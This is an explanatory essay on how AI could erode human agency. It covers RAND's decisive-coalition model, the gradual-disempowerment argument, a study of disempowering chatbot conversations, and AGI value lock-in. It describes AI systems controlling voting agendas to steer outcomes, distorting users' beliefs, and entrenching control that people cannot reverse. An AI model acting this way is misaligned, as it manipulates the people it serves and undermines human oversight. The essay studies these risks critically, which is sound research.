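Suppose a country has free elections and honest counts, but both main parties rely on the same AI system to draft the national budget because neither has staff who could write another one. The ministries can't carry out a policy that the system has not planned. Voters can throw out the government, but they will get almost the same budget from the next one.

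A single vote almost never decides an election, so this kind of agency belongs to voters as a group. One test for it is whether policy would change if a large majority wanted it to. The losers of a fair election still have agency by this test, because they would have won with more support. Hungary's voters had this agency when they removed a powerful incumbent. Voters in the imaginary country lack it because no majority is large enough to change the budget.

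The right to vote is also only part of what citizens need. Giovanola's paper on AI and democratic citizenship divides citizens' agency into epistemic, social, political and civic kinds. AI can weaken epistemic agency through disinformation or because people leave their judgement to machines, and it can weaken civic agency through surveillance. Election monitoring that covers only the vote count would not detect either loss.

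### A population designed to approve of its ruler

William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes a dictatorship whose subjects sincerely support it. After AGI, most new beings would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences. With advanced enough technology, people could probably choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who controlled these choices could fill the world with supporters. MacAskill thinks this is much more likely than a dystopia like *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which many people secretly hate the regime.

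Such a ruler would not need to watch his subjects, because he would know they would never rebel. MacAskill concludes that the dictatorship need not be totalitarian. This is right if totalitarianism means surveillance and terror. But totalitarian governments also try to control what people believe, and it is hard to imagine more complete control than choosing people's beliefs before those people exist.

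One could argue that these people have all the agency they could want, because they want this ruler and they have him. Since he needs no police, they might be able to overthrow him if they changed their minds. They didn't choose their starting values, but nobody does, because everyone gets them from genes, parents and schools. Some people also like to defer. Adults join armies and monasteries knowing they will have to obey.

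How people use chatbots provides some evidence of this. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. They suggest this might reflect a robust human desire to defer, though it might also mean people's immediate reactions are a poor guide to their longer-term interests.

The opposite answer is that these people lack agency because the ruler has chosen their goals for them. Parents also shape their children's goals, but children meet other people and often end up disagreeing with their parents. The ruler's designers would try to prevent such disagreement. His subjects' approval also isn't evidence that he governs well, because they would have approved of any ruler who had designed them to.

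This second answer seems stronger to me. The ability to contest a decision is worth very little if somebody has made sure nobody will ever want to use it. But the argument doesn't apply to everyone who is content. A satisfied voter who could help remove the government next year has agency, even if she never wants to remove it. Whether the designed population's lives would be bad is a separate question.

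Contentment is therefore poor evidence that people have agency. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, the forecaster Paul Saffo warned that those who manage AI may grant people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity." Regret is more useful evidence of lost agency. Some people in the chatbot study sent messages the AI had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". But regret could not be used to detect the loss in a population designed never to feel it.

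### Measuring the effect on individuals

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They count people as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development might come to believe wrongly that the forest it would clear is scrubland. Or they might know the facts and want to save the forest, but send an AI-written comment that doesn't express their view.

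The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 such cases daily. Rates were higher in conversations about subjects such as relationships and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

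The study mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. Transcripts also can't show whether citizens as a whole are losing influence, because a country could leave every important decision to machines even if it had no manipulative chatbots.

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the research organisation RAND, try to measure agency in groups. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

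Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. The metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems take over seats.

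| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Adding the first AI member reduces the number of all-human coalitions the most, from ten to four. With two AI members, the humans can still decide without them, but only if all three humans agree. With three, the AI members can decide alone, and the two remaining humans can do nothing without the support of at least one of them. There are always ten minimal coalitions of three members, and each seat belongs to six of them, so in this example only the composition of the coalitions shows that people are losing control.

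Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose agency. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If two members leave an all-human committee of five and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The smallest decisive group has shrunk from three people to two, though it is still entirely human.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, and they can do so without replacing anyone. If the original committee keeps its five people and adds two AI members, a majority rises from three votes to four, so four of the five people must agree if they want to act without AI support. Only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are all human.

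In agenda control, AI systems have no votes but influence which options people vote on. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes this as the most subtle of the three. If AI removes an option before people see the list, they may never know it existed.

Even the order of voting can be enough. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains a problem that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, in which majority preferences run in a circle. Suppose five people must choose between spending money on hospitals, spending it on roads and cutting taxes:

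- Two prefer hospitals, then roads, then the tax cut.
- Two prefer roads, then the tax cut, then hospitals.
- One prefers the tax cut, then hospitals, then roads.

Hospitals beat roads by three votes to two, roads beat the tax cut by four to one, and the tax cut beats hospitals by three to two. An AI that schedules the votes can make hospitals win by putting roads against the tax cut first, because roads win that vote and then lose to hospitals. Starting with hospitals against the tax cut makes roads win, and starting with hospitals against roads makes the tax cut win. The AI can produce any of the three results if the members vote for what they prefer each time and don't realize what the AI is doing, even though all ten minimal winning coalitions still consist only of humans.

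### The end state

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Nobody outside it can form a group that can change anything, including who belongs to the coalition.

Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not regain control from AI systems. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back. By then, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from every institution that relied on it would be costly and complicated.

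However, we can't tell from the formal end state alone whether people have lost power to AI. A committee of five AIs that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, so it has not reached the end state, even though no human has any say. A human dictator has reached it without any AI, because he is a decisive coalition of one. A group of five people who must all agree has also reached it, because their only minimal coalition is the whole group. But each of the five has a veto, which gives them far more power than a dictator's subjects have.

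The end state describes how concentrated decision-making is, regardless of who is in the single coalition. This makes the model useful for studying dictatorship as well as AI, but we can't use the number of coalitions to detect human disempowerment unless we also know who is in them and who is left out.

### What the count misses

The metrics work best where seats and voting rules are clear. Decisive coalitions are much harder to list in a market or a culture, where nobody holds a vote. Even on a committee, people can keep all their seats and still lose influence.

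In 2025 it emerged that the American general William Taylor had consulted ChatGPT when making leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers. The decisions were formally his, and counting coalitions cannot tell us how much the chatbot influenced them. It also cannot tell us whether people still have the skills to judge what an AI recommends, or whether anyone will carry out what they vote for. By this measure, the imaginary voters would appear to have full control even though their budget cannot be changed.

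*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a way to measure the influence of advice. In slightly simplified notation, its index is

D(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

where V(alone) is what a person could have achieved without an AI adviser, V(t) is the value of the course they are on at time t after dealing with it, and E means the expected value. If someone could have achieved 70 alone and their expected result with the adviser is 60, the index is 10. A helpful adviser brings it down.

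Both values are based on the person's original goals, so the index measures how much less able someone has become to get the things they still want. It does not cover changes in the goals themselves, which the paper leaves for future work. Researchers would need a different measure to study an adviser who gradually made people want something else, or a ruler who designed his subjects.

In the interview, Boudreaux suggests some simpler signs to follow over time: how often people override an AI's recommendation, how long they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. A falling override rate is easy to misread, because it might mean either that the AI has improved and needs less correction or that its users have stopped checking. Someone could tell these apart by planting a few errors and seeing whether people catch them.

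No agreed measure exists yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), published two months after the RAND model, still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It also repeats earlier calls for research on how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and on where the tipping points are.

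### Keeping decisions reversible

Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of decisive coalitions as part of AI risk. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

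A minimum level of human participation can give people the power to block decisions without giving them the power to make any. Suppose a committee of three humans and two AI members needs four votes to act. Any four members include at least two humans, so the AI members can't decide anything alone. The humans can't either, and would need an AI member's vote even to remove the AI members. For people to be able to reverse the arrangement, at least one all-human group must have enough votes to decide who holds the seats.

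They also need to be able to do the work themselves. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise and institutional knowledge to do so. Organisations could test this by switching the AI off for a while, much as the researchers did in the trial with fractions. A hospital could have its doctors examine patients without AI and compare their results with those from before the hospital introduced it. Chin and colleagues cite evidence that doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths.

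An organisation might pass such a test and still be unable to return to human decision-making if its competitors kept using AI. One organisation's result also wouldn't show whether a whole society could go back. Klarna found people to hire because other companies had kept employing and training customer service staff. If they had all replaced their staff at the same time, Klarna might have found few experienced people to hire.

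## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing it

People might gradually lose influence if nearly every company, army and ministry replaced them with AI over the same few decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improves slowly, nobody plots to take power and each AI system does what its owner asks.

### The argument

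1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
2. AI will come to do most of that work better or more cheaply, so institutions will need people less.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that keep people in place anyway.
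4. Institutions that no longer need people drift away from what people want, and people's deliberate ways of steering them lose force too.
5. Losses in the economy, in culture and in the state reinforce one another.
6. Past some point, people no longer have the money, skills or political power to reverse the process.

Someone in a rich country can easily buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer earns a wage too. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work, most wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

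Many of the ways people deliberately steer institutions also depend on being needed. A strike works when the employer can't easily replace the strikers, and a boycott works when the company can't do without the customers.

People could lose influence and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people get richer but make a smaller share of economic and political decisions. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little say in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Some writers would accept the comfortable version, but their judgement of its value doesn't affect how likely it is.

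### A government that needs neither workers nor soldiers

Rulers gave ordinary people the vote largely because they needed something from them, according to *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of the research. Governments found it easier to raise mass armies when they also extended political rights, and most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also led to higher taxes, and the people who paid them wanted a say in return. By the late nineteenth century, British and American factory owners needed educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to those in power.

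Fear of revolution seems to have mattered less, since von Knebel finds little correlation between democracy and how heavily armed a population is. Von Knebel acknowledges that the whole historical case draws on only a few countries and that the many possible causes are hard to separate. The evidence therefore supports the idea that need produced democracy but doesn't prove it.

Taxes on AI profits could remove much of a government's need for revenue from its people. If people's work and spending supply 80% of its revenue, a month-long general strike could cost it nearly 7% of a year's income. If AI companies supply 95% and people only 5%, the same strike would cost it about 0.4%.

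The government also has less financial reason to invest in people. Suppose a billion dollars spent on schools raises what pupils later produce by five billion, and the government takes 30% of that in tax. It gets back 1.5 billion, so even a selfish government would fund the schools. If AI cuts the value of the pupils' extra skills to a fifth, the government gets back only 300 million. It may still pay for schools because voters insist or because ministers care about children, but it no longer loses money by closing them.

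Automated police and soldiers would remove the need for people willing to use force. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI drafts statutes, interprets them and decides cases, fewer officials can use their discretion to soften a harsh rule. The rules may also become so complicated that citizens can't challenge them without an AI of their own.

### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Some governments already depend less on their citizens than others. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and of powerful families, and people who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in government.

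Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine built on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. The "resource curse" is the tendency of some resource-rich countries to neglect their people and govern badly. Drago and Laine argue that AGI would have a similar effect on governments and companies everywhere, because whoever gets their income from AI has little reason to invest in people. They put more weight on the incentives of powerful people than Kulveit and colleagues, who think that even the powerful might end up with little control.

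The comparison understates the danger in one way, because oil pays for a state but can't run it:

| What a government needs | Tax-funded state | Oil state | State funded by AI profits, once AI can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Workers and consumers | Oil buyers, mostly abroad | AI companies |
| Force | Soldiers and police | Soldiers and police, some of them foreign | Machines |
| Administration | Officials | Officials | AI systems |

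The comparison with oil may overstate the danger in another way. Von Knebel describes a theory that rich people tolerate democracy more readily when they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then can't tax them too heavily. Oil fields can't move and data centres can't move easily, but profits and copies of a model can. If AI wealth is mobile, its owners have less to fear from voters, but governments would find it harder to tax, and they would need that revenue to replace lost wages.

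Norway shows that a country can have enormous resource wealth and stay democratic. It had been a democracy for generations when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969, and it now saves the revenue in a public fund and limits by rule how much the government spends each year. Botswana is harder to explain if resource wealth undermines democracy, because it was very poor and newly independent when it began to mine diamonds. It has held regular elections since 1966, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed throughout.

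These countries show that a government with its own income can still listen to its people. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, and Norway conscripts its soldiers, so its government has always depended on them. Norway and Botswana had also set up their democratic institutions before the money arrived. If that explains their success, the best time to protect people's influence is before AI profits replace wages as the main source of government revenue.

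Most pensioners neither work nor fight, but democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners live among workers who have reasons to support them, since those workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet had to look after a population in which almost nobody works or fights.

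### Whether institutions served people in the first place

Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to work, leave or fight back. Slave owners needed slaves and still treated them terribly. Needing people is therefore not enough to make institutions serve them, but AI would still weaken the position of everyone who has those options today.

Even in democracies, ordinary people may have less influence than the argument assumes. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what different groups wanted. After accounting for the wishes of economic elites and organised interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy.

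Kulveit and colleagues need only claim that people now have some protection that AI could remove. They don't claim that institutions are just or that they satisfy people completely. If Gilens and Page are right, more of that protection comes from people's usefulness than from their votes, so automation threatens the more important part. Preserving today's political institutions would then not be enough, because those institutions would have to give people influence that they have never had.

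### Whether employers need fewer people

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. This figure comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, as described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The gap comes almost entirely from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

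This is roughly what the early stages of replacement might look like. Drago and Laine expected companies to automate junior jobs first, which a firm can do without dismissing anyone. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the main white-collar sectors, which account for over 40% of American output, have also kept growing while shedding jobs.

But AI is only one possible cause. The same summary mentions companies that hired too many people during the pandemic and have since simplified their operations. The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and it is only about 1% of American jobs. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar work was shrinking, so employers as a whole still needed more people.

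McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) projects that the American economy could continue to create more jobs than automation replaces over the next decade, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. It projects that much of the growth will be in healthcare, construction and management. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that mass unemployment is imminent, but it doesn't settle what happens if AI and robots become able to do the new jobs as well.

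Kulveit and colleagues also present a scenario, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first because AI makes workers more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Good employment figures today are therefore compatible with disaster later, which makes the argument hard to refute or confirm with current data.

### How much people already delegate

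AI companies have the best models and face close competition, so they should be among the first to hand work over to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Even so, it suggests how quickly a company can shift the lead on its most valuable work from people to AI.

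AI seems to be taking on judgement as well as routine labour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Outside Anthropic's research teams, people still direct much of the work they do with AI. The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Users who knew more about their subject got more work out of each instruction, which gives them a reason to keep their expertise.

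People delegated something consequential in more than half of the roughly 250,000 Claude conversations examined in one study, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026).

### Whether competition forces people out

These figures show that people delegate when AI is useful, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that those who refuse to delegate will lose out to those who do. The payments company Klarna stayed in business after bringing back human workers, though AI could not do all of the work well at the time.

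Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect the pressure to grow. A company can copy a trained AI system in moments, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow rules on minimum wages and safety, few of which apply to AI. Expectations add to the pressure. If students think AI will soon read medical scans, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will have to buy the AI sooner.

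A government can remove some of this pressure by making everyone follow the same rule. If every hospital must have a doctor approve each diagnosis, no hospital loses patients to a cheaper rival that diagnoses without them. Governments could also tax AI labour as heavily as human labour. Such rules work best for services that people buy locally, because exporters and armies face foreign rivals that don't have to follow them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the strongest economies might end up being those whose people have the least power.

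### What people believe and value

Until now, ideas have spread only through people. An ideology could do a lot of harm, but one that destroyed the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit will weaken once AI systems write, recommend and read much of a culture's content.

A pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. One example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney did little damage, but users and journalists wrote about it, their articles became training data, and models from other companies can now show the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

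The best evidence about individual users is still the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, which covered the week from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. An AI model rated each conversation, and Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
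|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs of actual harm were rarer. About one conversation in 2,100 showed a user adopting a distorted belief and acting on it, and about one in 5,600 showed a user acting against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always tell it.

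The users usually asked the chatbot what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted its answer with little resistance. Those who later showed signs of having acted against their values gave lower ratings than average, but those who had come to believe something false and acted on it kept giving good ratings. People can therefore notice some losses of agency, but someone with a distorted picture of the world may see no reason to complain.

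Sharma and colleagues suggest how this might connect to gradual disempowerment. Before AI competes with people directly, people working with AI will compete with people working without it. If the people working with AI win but their work no longer expresses what they value, economically important work will drift away from human values.

Their own data give this idea little support so far. The potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, where commercial pressure is strong. Part of the difference comes from the definition of disempowerment, which concerns personal values and so hardly applies to writing code.

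An assistant that serves its user faithfully could still affect culture by slowing it down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal AI assistant. Circumstances change, and people's values gradually adapt. But each assistant also pulls its user towards its own picture of that user's values, which is always slightly out of date. Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes, their equations imply that a user's values trail behind circumstances by

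(v / l) × (1 + p / r)

where v is how fast circumstances change, l is how fast people learn from experience, p is how strongly the assistant pulls, and r is how fast it updates its picture of the user. If p is 0.2 and r is 0.05, people trail five times as far behind as they would without an assistant. If the assistant updates four times as fast, they trail only twice as far behind.

In this model, people keep using the assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when both are out of touch with the world. The result depends on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past views. An assistant that introduced its user to new arguments might do the opposite.

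### How losses could spread

People usually expect one part of society to correct another, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the influence these parts have on each other can also do harm. For decades, for example, tobacco companies used their money to influence lawmakers and the public.

The tobacco case also shows that society can eventually correct a harm. In the mid-1960s over 40% of American adults smoked. The share is now well under half that, because researchers, campaigners, courts and governments turned against the industry. But this took a long time, and the people responsible had jobs, votes and expertise that the companies could not take away. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken all the people and institutions capable of such a correction at about the same time.

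Suppose companies stop paying wages, and the government responds by taxing AI and giving everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for almost everything, and it needs very little from them. If ministers threaten to cut the payments, people can't threaten to stop paying taxes in return. Restoring people's incomes this way therefore makes it more dangerous for them to lose political power.

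### Whether people could reverse it

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) uses a scenario set around 2049 to try to show why people could not take back the power they had gradually lost. If they always could, a later generation might end the disempowerment.

In this scenario, AI systems choose which information reaches officials and favour whatever attracts attention. Governments respond to visible crises and neglect slow problems, such as a growing risk of economic collapse. Crisis work takes money and staff from prevention, so the experts who understood the slow problems leave. Human deliberation then seems slow and expensive, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. Eventually nobody has the skill to challenge the AI's recommendations, which still follow goals that people set decades earlier.

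Sahoo gives reasons for most of these steps, and some of them are familiar from ordinary politics. The argument is weaker at its start, where Sahoo assumes that the AI systems governments use will favour attention-grabbing news, as social media feeds do. A government could instead ask its AI to look for neglected dangers, which might make the government less short-sighted than it is now.

The permanence is an assumption too. In simplified notation, Sahoo's main equation is

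next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

where C is people's capacity to challenge AI decisions, D is the share of decisions they delegate, and U is 1 in years when they don't use that capacity and 0 otherwise. With full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17% a year, and only about 2% is left after twenty years. Nothing in the equation can make capacity rise. Sahoo tries faster and slower rates of loss and finds that people always reach a point of no return, after between 8 and 50 years. But an equation in which capacity can only fall will give that answer for any steady loss, however small.

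If governments instead train new experts and restore 5% of the missing capacity each year, capacity levels off at about 23% of its original value, even with full delegation. Whether that is enough to recover depends on where the point of no return lies, and Sahoo gives no evidence for its location. Sahoo argues that such a point exists because rebuilding human expertise would have to compete for money with very efficient AI. That is plausible, but voters could choose to fund human expertise even if it is less efficient.

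Sahoo tests the idea against the American federal budget and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% of all federal spending to 52%. Those percentages can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Officials also had not yet delegated much to AI for most of that period. At best, the figures show that governments neglect prevention even without AI.

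One of Sahoo's warnings holds up without the model. A government might let citizens appeal AI decisions but have other AI systems review the appeals and reject nearly all of them. The procedure would make the decisions look legitimate, and officials might then feel free to delegate even more to AI. The number of successful appeals would therefore be more informative than the existence of an appeals office.

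### Acting while people still have power

The strongest objection to the argument is that people can see the problem coming and can still vote for policies to deal with it. They could tax AI profits, reserve certain decisions for humans, ban AI systems from owning property and guarantee everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues recommend several of these measures and believe it is still possible to intervene.

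They doubt that such laws would last. The more wealth a restriction sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it or lobbying against it, and countries without the restriction may pull ahead. Also, if wages rise before they collapse, voters will feel best off in the years when they should be acting. These are good reasons to expect the laws to be too weak or too late, but they don't show that the laws are impossible. The argument is most convincing as an account of what happens if governments do little.

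AI could also make ordinary people more powerful. A trustworthy AI assistant could read every bill before parliament, tell its user how each one would affect them, and negotiate on their behalf. Only rich people and large companies can now afford to pay others to do this. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposed remedies. This would work only if people can check whom the delegate works for and rich people don't buy much better ones.

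Good representation can't fully replace bargaining power, though. A union's negotiator gets results partly because the members could strike. Competition could also lead each business owner's faithful delegate to correctly recommend replacing the staff, even if all the owners would prefer a society in which nobody did. The delegates might negotiate an agreement among the owners, but someone would still have to enforce it.

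Finally, people could live on what they own. Someone with enough shares in AI companies doesn't need a wage, and shareholders can vote on how a company behaves. At present this would leave most people out, because the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. A government could spread ownership more widely, for example through a public fund like Norway's.

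Even widespread ownership might not preserve people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs. People could similarly lose ground to AI if the law let AI-run organisations exist without human owners. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and such organisations own 10%, and both earn 20% a year. People spend a quarter of their earnings, while the organisations reinvest everything. After 40 years people are almost 270 times richer, but their share of capital has fallen to 62%, and after 52 years they own less than half.

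A law requiring every organisation to have human owners would prevent this, but it would not protect the owners from the state. Shares are legal claims, which have value only while courts and police enforce them. If the government no longer needs its citizens, their property depends on its goodwill, as their income does.

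## Whether AI could preserve and enforce a set of values indefinitely

A government that no longer needs its citizens could still fall or change course. Its leaders might die or quarrel, another country might invade, or the AI systems it relies on might slowly stop doing what their makers intended. Anyone who wanted a political order to last forever would have to prevent all of these.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that people could do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that it would become technically feasible some time after AGI arrives, and they say little about whether anybody would try. The argument has three steps:

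1. People could store a very detailed record of almost any set of values without losing any of it.
2. With enough investment, they could build an AGI-based institution, one whose essential work AI does, that competently pursues those values until something outside stops it or the values themselves tell it to stop.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

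The values could be a dictator's, but they could also be a ban on weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, or a rule that people settle things by voting.

In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines a hegemon that wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It lets this AGI run the country, or builds every police and military machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in a dispute. It keeps copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many places. From time to time it reloads the original to check whether the systems doing the daily work still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking what they meant.

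### Storing values in full detail

A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors thought. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but nobody in 1791 could have said whether police may read a phone's location history. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors have influenced the world for two thousand years but cannot tell us what they would think of a new technology.

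A stored mind could answer such questions. It could be a whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of a human brain, which Finnveden and colleagues think might follow soon after AGI. Their argument doesn't depend on emulation, though, because an AGI could instead spend years going through difficult cases with the founders until it could predict their answers, and its makers could then save it in that state.

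Saving the AGI preserves whatever it has learned, including its mistakes. If it misunderstood the founders on some point, every copy will misunderstand them in the same way for as long as the copies last.

### How copies correct each other

A single copy of stored data would not survive for millions of years, because cosmic rays flip bits and disks wear out. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and overwrite any that differs from the majority.

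Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail before the next comparison. The probability of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. With five copies at least three must fail, and the probability drops to about 0.001%. The last column below adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a single event that ruins every copy at once.

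| Copies | Yearly chance of a wrong majority, independent failures | With a 0.1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

If failures are independent, every two extra copies make a wrong majority at least 25 times less likely. Comparing three copies monthly instead of yearly also cuts the chance of losing the data within 1,000 years from about 26% to about 2.5%, because two copies then have to fail in the same month.

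A theorem in information theory shows that error-correcting codes can make the chance of an error in a long enough message as small as we like, using a fixed proportion of extra storage. Computers can also make mistakes while calculating, but they can run each step on several machines and carry forward the most common result. Finnveden and colleagues note that the number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation with a trillion steps therefore needs about twice as many machines per step as one with a million.

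The shared cause invalidates these calculations, because squaring 0.01 is correct only if the copies fail independently. If one event can ruin every copy, adding copies can't reduce the risk below the chance of that event. If the event has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 years is 63%.

Keeping copies far apart protects them from many events that could otherwise damage them all. A meteor that destroys one data centre won't touch another on a different continent, so Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy every copy. But distance does little against an intruder who can send all the copies the same false update. Once they had all accepted it, comparing them would not reveal the error. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control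 a dominant institution would need, because centralised power might allow a hack to do worldwide damage that would otherwise be impossible.

### Why an AI system's values might drift

Even an AGI stored without errors has to learn about a world its makers never saw. Learning changes the AGI and might change its goals too. Error correction can't prevent this kind of value drift, because the computer is working correctly.

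The problem would disappear if engineers could keep an AGI's goals in a separate part of the system that learning didn't change. Finnveden and colleagues think this may be possible but don't assume it is. The values of human beings, the only general intelligence we know, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking.

Hunger, ageing and pressure from other people all change human values, and an AI system need not be subject to any of them. Protecting it from new information and arguments would be harder. Its goals would also depend on concepts that can stop fitting the world. Suppose an AGI enforces its founders' constitution, which gives every citizen one vote, and two centuries later a rich citizen makes a million digital copies of herself. Counting the copies as citizens would let her decide elections, while excluding them would leave a million beings who think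 and feel as she does without rights. The AGI could interpret the constitution either way without malfunctioning, and the two interpretations would lead to very different countries.

It is therefore hard to say what counts as drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some signs. The system's goals may plainly contradict what the founders said. The original version of the system, given a fair summary of the new reasoning, may judge confidently that the reasoning breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken. Or the system's answer may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it received the arguments.

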